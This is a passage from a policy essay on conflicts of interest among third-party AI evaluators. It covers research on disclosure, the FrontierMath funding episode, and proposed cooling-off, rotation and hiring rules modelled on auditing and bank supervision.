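| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who saw the warning moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. Cain and his co-authors suggest that some advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate. Others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

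The evidence that disclosure hurt the estimators is weaker than the evidence that it made advisers exaggerate. Even advisers with no conflict tended to guess too low, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. To correct for this, the researchers also compared the estimates with what unconflicted advisers had thought the jars were worth. By that measure disclosure still increased the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20.

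Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still leaned towards the suggestions. An official who reads "low risk" at the top of an evaluator's report might find that rating just as hard to disregard.

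Officials who read AI evaluations have more expertise than these students, so studies of doctors may be a better guide. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about its funding. The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones. But they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the US National Institutes of Health, even when the methods were the same, according to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012). Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down industry-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were high-quality or low-quality.

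The researchers worried about this because they thought a trial's rigour should affect its credibility more than its funding. Some discount is reasonable, since the Cochrane review found that sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often even when their methods looked just as good. But a rigorous trial leaves less room for bias, so it should lose less credibility than a sloppy one. A reader who discounted all developer-funded AI evaluations equally would be as suspicious of a score on a hacking task as of a judgement about overall risk.

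Other doctors hardly reacted to disclosure. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they considered a trial of a fictitious drug. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial among general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect either. Experts may therefore discount a conflicted report heavily or not at all, and an evaluator can't predict which. Psychiatrists in the Dutch study who met drug companies' representatives or took money from the companies considered the trial more credible. Many AI experts have ties to developers, so they may be similarly forgiving.

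Disclosure can also make people trust honest evaluators less than they should. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports this effect, which it calls a "disclosure penalty", in six experiments on advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. If disclosure is voluntary, an evaluator that lists every tie may look worse than a rival that lists only a few. A compulsory form with the same questions for everyone reduces this disadvantage.

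### Whether evaluators avoid ties they must reveal

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment could not refuse their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can. Their advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and advised people who could see only a small corner of it. The researchers paid advisees for accurate guesses, and paid advisers up to $10 if their advisees guessed much too high.

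In the first experiment, advisers had no choice about the conflict, and disclosure backfired again. About 67% of the advisers who had to disclose gave inflated advice, compared with 33% of those who did not. In the second, advisers could turn down the conflicted payment and earn $5 for an accurate answer instead. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, but only 33% did so when they had to reveal it. The people they advised were also more likely to get the right answer with disclosure (35%) than without it (14%). In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, disclosure similarly reduced the share who accepted the conflict, from 39% to 16%.

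In that experiment, about 24% of the advisers who could choose whether to disclose accepted the conflict, so voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure. But the experimenters told people whenever their adviser had declined to disclose, whereas few readers of an AI evaluation would notice that a statement was missing.

The laboratory sums were small, and a researcher might give up a few dollars to look honest but keep valuable shares. Sah and Loewenstein reply that more tempting ties are more damaging to reveal. They also cite the District of Columbia, where drug companies' marketing spending, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010 after the District made them disclose it. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether doctors or companies were responsible for the decline, and a recession in those years may have contributed.

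These results suggest that disclosure by evaluators does the most good when they can avoid or end the tie. A researcher can sell shares or decline a consulting contract, and an organisation can refuse a gift. But nobody can undo a past job at OpenAI, and no evaluator can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Disclosing such ties can still inform readers, but it can't deter anyone from having them.

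### How far the experiments apply to evaluators

Reputation might prevent the exaggeration among evaluators, who publish under their own names and need regulators to believe their next report, whereas the students in the coin-jar experiment were anonymous. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a similar experiment in which clients rated their advisers. The ratings curbed self-serving advice only when the conflict stayed hidden. When advisers had to disclose it, clients expected biased advice and the advisers gave it. Still, a regulator who can revoke a licence is a much stronger deterrent than a bad rating from another participant.

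A more important difference is that the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments knew the right answer, so they were lying when they inflated it. Evaluators who favour a developer when the evidence is ambiguous usually believe what they write. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many experiments with encouraging results make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. They think disclosed conflicts remain dangerous where bias is unintentional.

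This objection weakens the case for relying on readers more than it weakens the case for deterrence. Even if a shareholder's bias is unconscious, buying the shares is a deliberate choice, and a duty to disclose them can influence it.

Regulators can also demand the underlying evidence or order a second evaluation, which the estimators could not do. Members of the public who read a heavily redacted report are in much the same position as the estimators, who saw the jar for ten seconds.

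### Whether overseers learn where to look

An overseer with limited staff could use disclosures to decide which evaluations to inspect. The evidence for this use is thin, and most of it concerns whether disclosures are complete. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* examined 21 medical articles with 283 authors, of whom 116 had received relevant payments. About 77% of those paid disclosed all their payments, 10% disclosed only some and 13% disclosed none. An overseer who inspected only the declared conflicts would have missed the 13% who declared nothing.

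Researchers can find such omissions in medicine because drug companies publish what they pay doctors. In *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies*, for example, Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012) checked authors' disclosure statements against payment data from seven companies. AI developers publish nothing comparable, so only an overseer with access to their records could make the same check.

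Disclosure has already guided outside scrutiny of AI evaluators, since Bak-Coleman learned from METR itself that a METR evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. But he could not re-examine that person's work. An overseer should be able to do that, and *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) also recommends involving an outside party.

### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a benchmark made up of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tests models, announced it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, and according to The Decoder, they believed their work would stay confidential and that only Epoch AI would use it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the benchmark. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, published the same day, thanked OpenAI for its "support" without explaining what that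 support was.

In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors to the benchmark had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that its contract had prevented it from revealing the funding until around the launch of o3. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark but had agreed verbally not to train models on it.

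Epoch AI said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but a "holdout" set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI also admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work.

Even if OpenAI kept its promise, access could have given it an advantage by letting it try many versions of a model on the problems and keep whatever changes raised the score. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The gap between the claimed 25% and this result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because Epoch AI used a different set of problems and the released model was a smaller version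 tuned for everyday use, according to an article carried by BusinessGhana.

Epoch AI now discloses much more. On its *Funders* page, it lists its work for OpenAI and other developers, promises to disclose any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, and says that it invests some of its money in AI stocks.

More usefully, Epoch AI publishes results that help readers judge whether OpenAI's access matters. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI had and for those Epoch AI had held out. On the 290 problems in the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. On the 48 hardest problems, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the result on the hardest problems is the opposite of what one would expect if access had inflated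 the score.

The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the original holdout was weak because OpenAI would still see the questions. OpenAI still sees the questions in the easier tiers, but it has neither the questions nor the solutions for the 20 hardest problems that Epoch AI held out.

Epoch AI also changed its relationship with OpenAI. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns the successor benchmark it launched in July 2026, and anyone can buy the programs that check the answers. OpenAI, the only buyer at launch, is still a customer but no longer owns the test. The change fits Sah and Loewenstein's finding that people avoid conflicts they have to reveal, though Epoch AI may have had other reasons.

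Besides the issue with its funding, the benchmark had errors that no conflict-of-interest form would have revealed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI's June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

The late disclosure harmed the mathematicians most, because they could no longer decide whether to take part. A certificate signed before the work begins would prevent this, but only if the evaluator is free to name its funder in it. An overseer should therefore reject any contract that forbids the evaluator from doing so.

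### When to require recusal or a ban

Disclosure is enough when a tie is weak, as when an evaluator's relative has an unrelated job at the developer, or when readers can check the finding themselves. An evaluator with a substantial tie can give readers something more useful than a warning, as Epoch AI did with its separate scores.

Recusal is better than disclosure when one person has a strong tie to a developer and a colleague could do the work. If a researcher disclosed job talks with a developer but stayed on the evaluation, readers would have to guess how much the prospect of the job had affected the researcher's judgement, and the experiments suggest that they would guess badly.

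An evaluator can't resolve a conflict of interest by replacing one person if all its staff are under the same pressure, as they are when its fee depends on the result, or when the developer owns it or can veto its report. The law should ban these arrangements outright, especially since an honest evaluator can do its work without them.

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access, or on AI wealth for most of its donations, can't easily give up either. In the experiments, disclosure backfired when conflicts were unavoidable. It is better to weaken the dependence, for example by guaranteeing access for a fixed period or finding another source of money.

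## How cooling-off periods work and what one for evaluators would say

A cooling-off period can address two ties that disclosure handles badly, a past job at a developer and the hope of a future one. It makes people wait before evaluating a developer they used to work for, and before working for one they have evaluated. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, but each direction needs its own rule.

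### Joining an evaluator

A researcher who moves from Anthropic to METR may still feel loyal to old colleagues, own Anthropic shares, or have to judge a safeguard they helped to build. A cooling-off period helps only with loyalty. The shares give the researcher the same stake after a year, and a researcher who reviews their old safeguard is judging their own work however long they have waited.

Auditing rules mainly keep people from reviewing their own work. The SEC (2021) lets a company's former employee immediately join the accounting firm that audits it, as long as they don't take part in or influence the audit of any period in which they worked for the company. The European Union (2014) has a similar rule, which also covers jobs held during the audit. Under either rule, someone who left a company in December 2025 could help audit its 2026 accounts.

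AI models don't divide neatly into years the way accounts do. A model released in 2027 may depend on training methods and safety tests from 2025, so an engineer who left the developer in 2025 could evaluate their own work without anyone noticing. A fixed waiting period is cruder than the auditors' rule but easier to check.

US federal ethics rules include a cooling-off period for new officials. For a year after leaving an employer, they generally have to stay out of specific matters involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The period is two years if the employer gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 knowing that they might enter government. The two-year provision is worth copying for evaluators, because a developer could also give a generous leaving bonus to someone about to join its evaluator.

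### Leaving for a developer

A cooling-off period is supposed to make a job at OpenAI less tempting to an evaluator during the evaluation, because a salary that starts in a year is worth less than one that starts next month, and the job may be gone by the end of the wait. The wait can't undo any bias that the hope of a job has already caused.

A waiting period also covers people whom a rule on job discussions would miss. For example, a researcher who plans to apply to OpenAI as soon as the report is out has had no discussions to declare.

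Charnock and colleagues suggest that the cooling-off period could also apply to jobs at the developer's competitors, and cite banking and auditing as precedents. But the American rules in those fields cover only the company that the person examined or audited. A ban on joining competitors would mainly protect trade secrets, and in AI it would exclude an evaluator from almost every company that builds the most capable models. Confidentiality agreements can protect secrets while restricting the evaluator much less.

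### Rotation

Rotation limits how long the same person or firm may assess the same client, even if nobody changes jobs. The CEAOB, a committee of European audit overseers, says the EU's rotation rules are meant to address the familiarity threat. The terms can be confusing because Accountancy Europe (2022), which represents the accountancy profession, uses "cooling-off period" for the three years an audit partner must spend away from a client after rotating off, even though the partner keeps the same employer.

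After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*, 2002) required U.S. accounting firms to rotate the partners who audit listed companies. Under section 203, a firm may not audit a listed company if the lead partner or the partner who reviews the audit has worked on it in each of the previous five fiscal years. The SEC then bars those partners from both roles on that company's audit for five years. Other important partners may work on the audit for seven years and must then leave it for two.

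Unlike the United States, the EU also requires audit firms to rotate. Its regulation, in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, limits a firm to ten years with the same listed company, bank or insurer, followed by a gap of at least four years. Member states can extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it hires joint auditors. The partners in charge must leave the audit after seven years.

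These periods are far too long for AI, since most AI evaluators have existed for less than five years. Embedded evaluators probably also become familiar with a developer faster than auditors do with a client on an ordinary audit. A limit of two years in one developer's offices, followed by a year away, would be a reasonable start.

Small evaluators would find even that difficult. METR, with a staff of about 35, would have to replace its whole team at Anthropic while keeping the team's knowledge of the company's systems. The SEC waives rotation for accounting firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed clients if the PCAOB reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. An AI overseer could similarly exempt small evaluators if it reviewed their work every year. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluator's non-embedded staff could review the findings instead.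 This is cheaper but weaker, because the reviewers work for the same organisation as the team.

### Waiting rules for auditors, bank examiners and officials

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another officer of similar rank worked for the firm on the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. The SEC extends this to anyone who can influence the financial statements, such as a director or the general counsel. It exempts junior members of the audit team who spent ten hours or less on the work, and it allows exceptions in emergencies if the company's audit committee decides that the appointment is in investors' interest. A firm that breaks the rule may not issue its audit report.

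The wait can last longer than a year because the year is counted back from the start of an audit. Suppose the audit of a company's 2027 accounts starts in March 2027. If an auditor who last worked on the company's audit in June 2026 became its finance chief in July 2027, 13 months later, the move would still disqualify the audit firm.

The rule can also apply retroactively. A private company that lists on the stock market may have to file three years of audited accounts, and the SEC staff's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) applies the waiting rule to all three. An AI law would need a similar provision if it let developers submit evaluations done before it took effect.

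The European Union's *Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), as amended in 2014, restricts auditors personally. The partner in charge of an audit must wait before taking a key management post or a seat on the board or audit committee of the audited company. The wait is two years for a listed company, bank or insurer and one year for other companies. Colleagues on the audit who are approved auditors must wait one year. Member states set the penalties, which must include fines and temporary bans.

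Neither rule would affect most evaluators who join developers. Both cover only senior posts, because senior managers are the people who can mislead an auditor or exploit an old friendship with one. A METR researcher who joined Anthropic as an ordinary researcher could start the next day.

The rule for American bank examiners is a better model, and it fits Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. According to the Federal Register's *One Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), for one year after leaving the agency, a senior examiner may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank they examined. The penalty is a fine of up to $250,000, removal from the job together with a ban, or both. The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises many banks, can ban its former examiners from the whole industry for up to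 five years.

The cooling-off period for bank examiners applies only to those who had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two months of their final year. The same rule for AI evaluators would not cover the METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI would be long enough, but only its leader would have to wait before joining OpenAI.

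Most other former federal officials can take any job, but the main criminal statute restricts what they do in it. They may never try to influence the government on someone else's behalf over a specific matter they handled personally and substantially, such as a contract or an investigation. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year. Violations can lead to prison, for up to five years if wilful. Someone who tested models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could therefore usually join OpenAI immediately, as long as they didn't represent it to the government on the same matter. These restrictions protect the agency from lobbying but do little to stop evaluators from favouring a company they hope to join.

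### Whom the rule should bind

Under Section 206, an auditor can become a client's finance chief immediately, but the accounting firm then loses the right to audit that client.

This difference matters in California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Transluce are all based. California law voids nearly every contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court voided a term in a tax manager's contract that barred him, for 18 months after leaving the accounting firm, from doing the same kind of work for clients he had recently served. A term barring an evaluator's staff from joining developers they had just assessed would be much like that one, and since 2024 it has been unlawful for an employer even to include such a term in a contract.

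The ban applies to contracts, so a legislature can still create a waiting period by statute. California already has one for many of its former officials, who must wait a year before they can be paid to lobby their old agencies. Congress could create one for the whole country. Massachusetts would have more trouble using a statute to bind a researcher who lived and worked in San Francisco.

A statute that binds the worker, as the rules for EU auditors and bank examiners do, is the most direct option. It works even if the evaluator and the developer are both happy for the worker to move. But the fine falls on the person with the least money, and a developer that badly wanted a researcher could offer enough to cover a $250,000 fine. An industry ban would be a stronger deterrent.

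Disqualifying the evaluator, as section 206 does, leaves the worker free to change jobs and so avoids the problem with non-compete contracts. It works in auditing because a listed company must have an auditor and doesn't want to lose one mid-year. But an AI developer that disliked its evaluator could hire one member of the team and be rid of the whole organisation for a year. The evaluator couldn't prevent this, since it can't stop its staff from leaving. Where evaluations are voluntary, the developer wouldn't have to find a replacement.

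The third option is to forbid developers to hire evaluators during the cooling-off period. Federal procurement law has a similar rule. For a year, officials who had certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from the contractor, and a contractor that knowingly pays them also faces penalties. An overseer could enforce such a rule on developers fairly easily, because they are few, keep payroll records and already have duties under state AI laws. The fine would have to be large. Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation may be less than a sought-after researcher earns in a year.

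Developers could also accept the restriction in their contracts with evaluators, though it is unclear whether California courts would enforce it. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), an appeal court rejected a clause that barred a client from hiring any of its consultant's employees, but left open whether a narrower clause, limited to employees who had done work for that client, would be valid. An evaluation contract would need only the narrower clause.

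For people who leave an evaluator to join a developer, it is best if the cooling-off rule binds the developer. This puts the penalty on the party with the most money and stops a developer from removing an evaluator by hiring its staff. For people who join an evaluator, the rule should bind the evaluator, because it decides who works on what.

### A draft rule

A statute or a licence condition could include the following terms:

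- An evaluator must keep a developer's former employees and consultants off evaluations of that developer for 12 months after they leave it. They may not lead one for a further 12 months, and they may never judge their own earlier work.
- The 12 months become 24 if the developer gave the person a special leaving payment of more than $10,000.
- The person stays off for as long as they hold shares, options or unvested awards in the developer, even if the waiting period has ended.
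- A developer may not employ or pay anyone who has designed, carried out or approved an evaluation of it in the past 12 months. People who spent ten hours or less on the evaluation are exempt, unless they led or reviewed it.
- The developer may not compensate a recruit for the wait, whether through a larger signing bonus or by backdating the vesting of shares.
- An evaluator's employee who enters job talks with a developer must report them and stop evaluating it, and a colleague must review their work on it even if the talks fail.
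- Only the overseer may grant a waiver. It must do so in writing, in advance, and publish its reasons.
- If the evaluator has no suitable work for someone who is waiting to join a developer, a neutral fund pays their old salary for up to 12 months.

The list of roles is wider than in auditing because it includes junior researchers, whose judgements can shape the findings. It excludes administrative staff because they have no such influence.

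The twelve-month period is partly a guess. It matches the rules for American auditors and bank examiners, and it gives a developer time to release several models, so the developer would no longer be selling the model the evaluator assessed by the time the evaluator joined. A two-year wait would be hard to justify without evidence that one year was too short.

Unvested shares need their own clause because they give a former employee an interest in the developer's future. Most people forfeit them when they leave, but a developer may let someone keep them as a favour or in return for occasional advice. Anyone who keeps them should either give them up or evaluate only other companies. When an evaluator leaves to join a developer, the developer could grant shares on the day the evaluator accepts the job and let them vest during the cooling-off period, so the evaluator would lose almost nothing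 by waiting.

The term on job talks is close to what the SEC expects of the largest accounting firms, those with more than 500 listed audit clients. These firms must have written policies that require staff to promptly report job negotiations with an audit client. The firm must then immediately remove those staff from that client's audit and review their work on it, whether or not they take the job.

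Waivers should be rare but possible. The FDIC (2014) let its chair waive the wait for examiners of savings associations, but only if the chair certified in writing, case by case, that the waiver would not affect the integrity of the agency's supervision. An AI overseer might grant a waiver to someone whose employer, an evaluator, had closed, or let someone who had recently left a developer help investigate a serious accident in a system that few outsiders understood.

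Brundage and colleagues would be more flexible. If a long wait excluded too many experts, they would let a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who hadn't recently worked there. They acknowledge that the lead could be in charge in name only while the subcontractor did all the work, but they don't consider this a decisive objection. A waiver could allow the same arrangement if it required a colleague without recent employment at the developer to check the subcontractor's results. Recent employees wouldn't need a waiver to answer the team's factual questions.

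Many people could stay on full salary during the cooling-off period by working on the evaluator's other projects, because the period starts when they last work on the developer's evaluation, not when they leave the evaluator. But anyone who has accepted a job at OpenAI also has a reason to be hard on Anthropic, so they couldn't evaluate OpenAI's competitors either. That leaves work such as building tests and analysis tools, and a small evaluator may not have a year's worth of it.

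### One career under three rules

Suppose Mira, an engineer, leaves the invented developer Corvane on 31 March 2027 and joins the eight-person evaluator Larkfield on 1 May. She sells her Corvane shares that October. She last works on an evaluation of Corvane on 30 November 2028. In January 2029 a Corvane recruiter writes to her, and on 1 February she accepts a job due to start on 1 March.

The table applies a simple 12-month wait in three versions, which differ only in whom they bind.

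| Date | Rule binds Mira | Rule disqualifies Larkfield | Rule binds Corvane |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027: Larkfield evaluates Corvane | Mira must stay off the team | Larkfield may do the work only if Mira stays off the team | No effect |
| June to November 2028: Larkfield evaluates Corvane again | Mira may take part | Mira may take part | Mira may take part |
| 1 March 2029: Mira's planned start at Corvane | She must wait until 1 December | She may start | Corvane must wait until 1 December |
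| April 2029: a third evaluation is due | Larkfield may do it | Larkfield may not do it if Mira has joined Corvane | Larkfield may do it |
| Penalty if Mira starts in March | Mira pays a fine | Larkfield loses the work | Corvane pays a fine |

The version that binds Corvane has no effect in September 2027, when Mira has been gone for only five months and still owns shares, because Corvane isn't hiring anyone. The draft rule therefore gives Larkfield a separate duty to keep her off the team. She could take part in the 2028 evaluation, 14 months after leaving, but not lead it. If she had kept her shares until that August, she would have had to stay off the team until she sold them.

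A rule that covered only job talks would not have affected the 2028 evaluation, because the recruiter wrote to Mira after it had ended. If she had hoped for the job all along, only the prospect of a wait could have made it less tempting. Under the draft rule, she would spend the ten months from February to the end of November at Larkfield, unable to evaluate Corvane or its competitors. Larkfield, which has eight employees, would have to find her other work, or the neutral fund would have to pay her.

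## What cooling-off periods prevent and what they cost

The case for making evaluators wait before they join a developer depends on three claims being true. The hope of a job must make some evaluators lenient, a wait must weaken that influence, and the gain in honesty must outweigh the talent that evaluation organizations lose because of the rule. Research on other professions mostly supports the first claim, with some important exceptions. There is much less evidence about the other two.

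### Whether the hope of a job makes people lenient

Many patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office leave to join the law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied about 1.02 million applications. Examiners who later moved to a law firm had a grant rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for applications filed by the firm that hired them than for those filed by other firms. The office assigns applications almost at random, so examiners couldn't have caused this gap by picking strong applications from firms they liked. The patents they granted on their future employers' applications also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21–27% less often.

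These examiners were also generous to firms that never hired them. Their grant rate was about five percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, which they presumably might have liked to join. They also favoured their future employers more in years when law firms were hiring. So an examiner could go easy on a firm without being promised a job or even talking to the firm.

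Financial analysts are a closer match for AI evaluators, because they often join a company they have been judging. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but not those of other firms. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found that stock analysts issued biased earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations in the year before they joined a firm they covered.

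Senior regulators can be lenient too. Each American state has a commissioner who checks, among other things, that insurers have enough money to pay claims. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) found that 38% of commissioners went on to work in the insurance industry, and that these commissioners were more lenient in office than the others. Insurers in their states overstated their capital by up to 10% during the 2008 financial crisis.

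### When a job rewards skill

Other researchers have found that people who hope for a job in the industry do better work. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings of complex securities between 2000 and 2009. Investment banks created these securities and often hired the analysts who rated them. Analysts whose ratings were one standard deviation more accurate than those of colleagues with similar work were 78% (5.5 percentage points) more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank.

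This could simply mean that banks hire good analysts, so Kempf looked at changes in an analyst's job prospects that had little to do with the analyst, such as sudden shifts in banks' demand for staff. When the chance of a job rose by one standard deviation, ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate, which suggests that analysts worked harder when banks were more likely to hire them.

But Kempf also found signs of favours. Optimism about a bank's deals improved an analyst's chances of getting a job at that bank, though optimistic analysts were no more likely to get a job at a bank in general. ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector* reports that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities began to worsen during their last year at Moody's.

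Lawyers at the SEC are the other main evidence against the simple story that regulators go easy on an industry to get jobs there. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. About 31% of them left for private law firms, and the toughest of these joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Future recruits of a firm at the 75th percentile for this specialisation had won 28% more in damages than those of a median firm, and were 7.4% more likely to have charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers were softer on some measures if they worked in Washington or joined a firm with many former SEC staff.

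The results differ partly because employers hire for different reasons. They can hire people to reward a favour, which encourages leniency, or for their skill, which encourages hard and visible work. The SEC's lawyers joined law firms rather than the companies they had prosecuted, so their toughness did not harm their future employers and proved that they knew the job. Credit analysts could also prove their skill, because a bad rating of a security often comes to light within a few years. But if an AI evaluator rates a model "low risk" when it should have been "moderate risk", nobody may ever find out.

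In AI evaluation, the effect of hoping for a job at the developer therefore depends on the task. A researcher who would like to work at Anthropic has good reason to find holes in its monitoring system, since each one shows skill and helps the company. But concluding that a model's overall risk is moderate instead of low shows little skill and could delay a release. Evaluators who hope for a job are more likely to be lenient in these overall judgements, which regulators and the public rely on most.

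The SEC study by deHaan and colleagues also covered only the cases that the SEC brought, so it would have missed a lawyer who did a favour by not bringing a case. An evaluator who decided not to follow up an awkward result would be just as hard to catch. For this reason, and because evaluators would be joining the company they had judged, the studies of analysts are a better guide than the study of lawyers.

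### What a wait does to the incentive

A simple model shows how a waiting period could help. Suppose that shading a report in the developer's favour raises an evaluator's chance of a job there by *p*, and that the job is worth *V* more to the evaluator than staying put. There is a chance *q* that someone discovers the shading, which would cost the evaluator *C*. Leaving conscience aside, the evaluator gains from shading the report if

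*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*

Here *p* is only the amount by which leniency raises an evaluator's chance of being hired by the developer. An evaluator who would get the job anyway gains nothing by softening a report, and if the developer hires for skill, a weak report could lower the chance of being hired, making *p* negative.

The following numbers are invented. The developer pays $350,000 a year more than the evaluator's present employer, and the evaluator would stay for four years, so *V* is $1.4 million. A lenient report raises the evaluator's chance of getting the job by ten percentage points. There is a 5% chance of discovery, which would cost the evaluator $1 million in lost earnings and reputation. Each year of delay makes the job worth 10% less.

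| Situation | Extra chance of the job | Value of the job | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does shading pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 10% | $1.4 million | $140,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| One-year wait, job still likely | 10% | $1.26 million | $126,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| One-year wait, job doubtful | 3% | $1.26 million | $37,800 | $50,000 | No |
| No wait, but a colleague reviews the work, raising the chance of discovery to 15% | 10% | $1.4 million | $140,000 | $150,000 | No |

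Delay by itself does very little to deter shading. If the evaluator can still count on the favour, the wait would have to last almost ten years before shading stopped paying. Even if the evaluator lost a full year of the higher salary, working at the developer for three years instead of four, the expected gain would still be $105,000, about twice the expected cost.

A one-year wait therefore has to work mainly by making the job less certain. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a company and its regulator can trade leniency for jobs without discussing it, because both can see what happened to earlier regulators. Such a deal leaves no evidence for an investigator, but the regulator can't enforce it either. After a year, the manager who was grateful for a lenient report may have left, and the developer no longer needs anything from the person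 who wrote it. In the example, an evaluator no longer benefits from shading a report once leniency adds less than about four percentage points to the chance of a job.

Even with a cooling-off period, a developer has a reason to reward evaluators who wrote favorable reports by hiring them as soon as their waits end. It will need more evaluations, and current evaluators will notice whom it hires. The rule makes this practice slower to establish and harder for evaluators to recognize, but a patient developer could keep it going.

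The model also reveals a loophole in the draft rule. A developer may not employ or pay a recent evaluator, but it may sign a contract with one the day after the report comes out, for a job that starts a year later. The evaluator would then have an enforceable promise almost at once, and the wait would affect only the value of the job. The rule should also forbid job offers until the 12 months are over. Corvane could then not have offered Mira a job before December 2029, and Larkfield would not have had to find ten months of work for someone who had already accepted a job with a developer. Corvane could still have hinted at a job, but Mira would have had to judge how likely the hint was to lead to one.

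### Evidence from existing restrictions

The most direct evidence that cooling-off periods change behaviour comes from insurance commissioners. After cooling-off laws made it harder to move into the industry, commissioners who later did so became stricter while in office. This suggests they had been lenient because they hoped for jobs, not simply because they liked insurers. State laws restricting the later careers of utility regulators seem to have had little effect on electricity prices, but those prices also depend on fuel costs and much else, so they are a poor measure of how strict a regulator is.

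Some restrictions on federal employees apply only to those whose base salary is above a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used payroll data on 22 million employees and found that salaries bunched just below that threshold. The pattern was strongest in agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials apparently gave up pay to avoid the restrictions, which suggests they expected the restrictions to hurt their job prospects.

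The same research is rare in estimating both the benefits of the restrictions and their effect on recruitment. According to *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary by the business school Drexel LeBow, removing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient and increase the supply of labour to the public sector by only 0.07%. Tightening them would reduce that supply by an estimated 0.14%. If these figures are right, the restrictions do a modest amount of good and barely reduce recruitment.

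The trade-off may well be less favourable in AI. The main federal restrictions mostly limit lobbying, whereas the draft rule would bar evaluators from working for a particular company for a year. That should deter more favours but also put off more recruits. The federal government can hire from most of the American workforce, while AI evaluation organisations need people with unusual skills whom developers also want.

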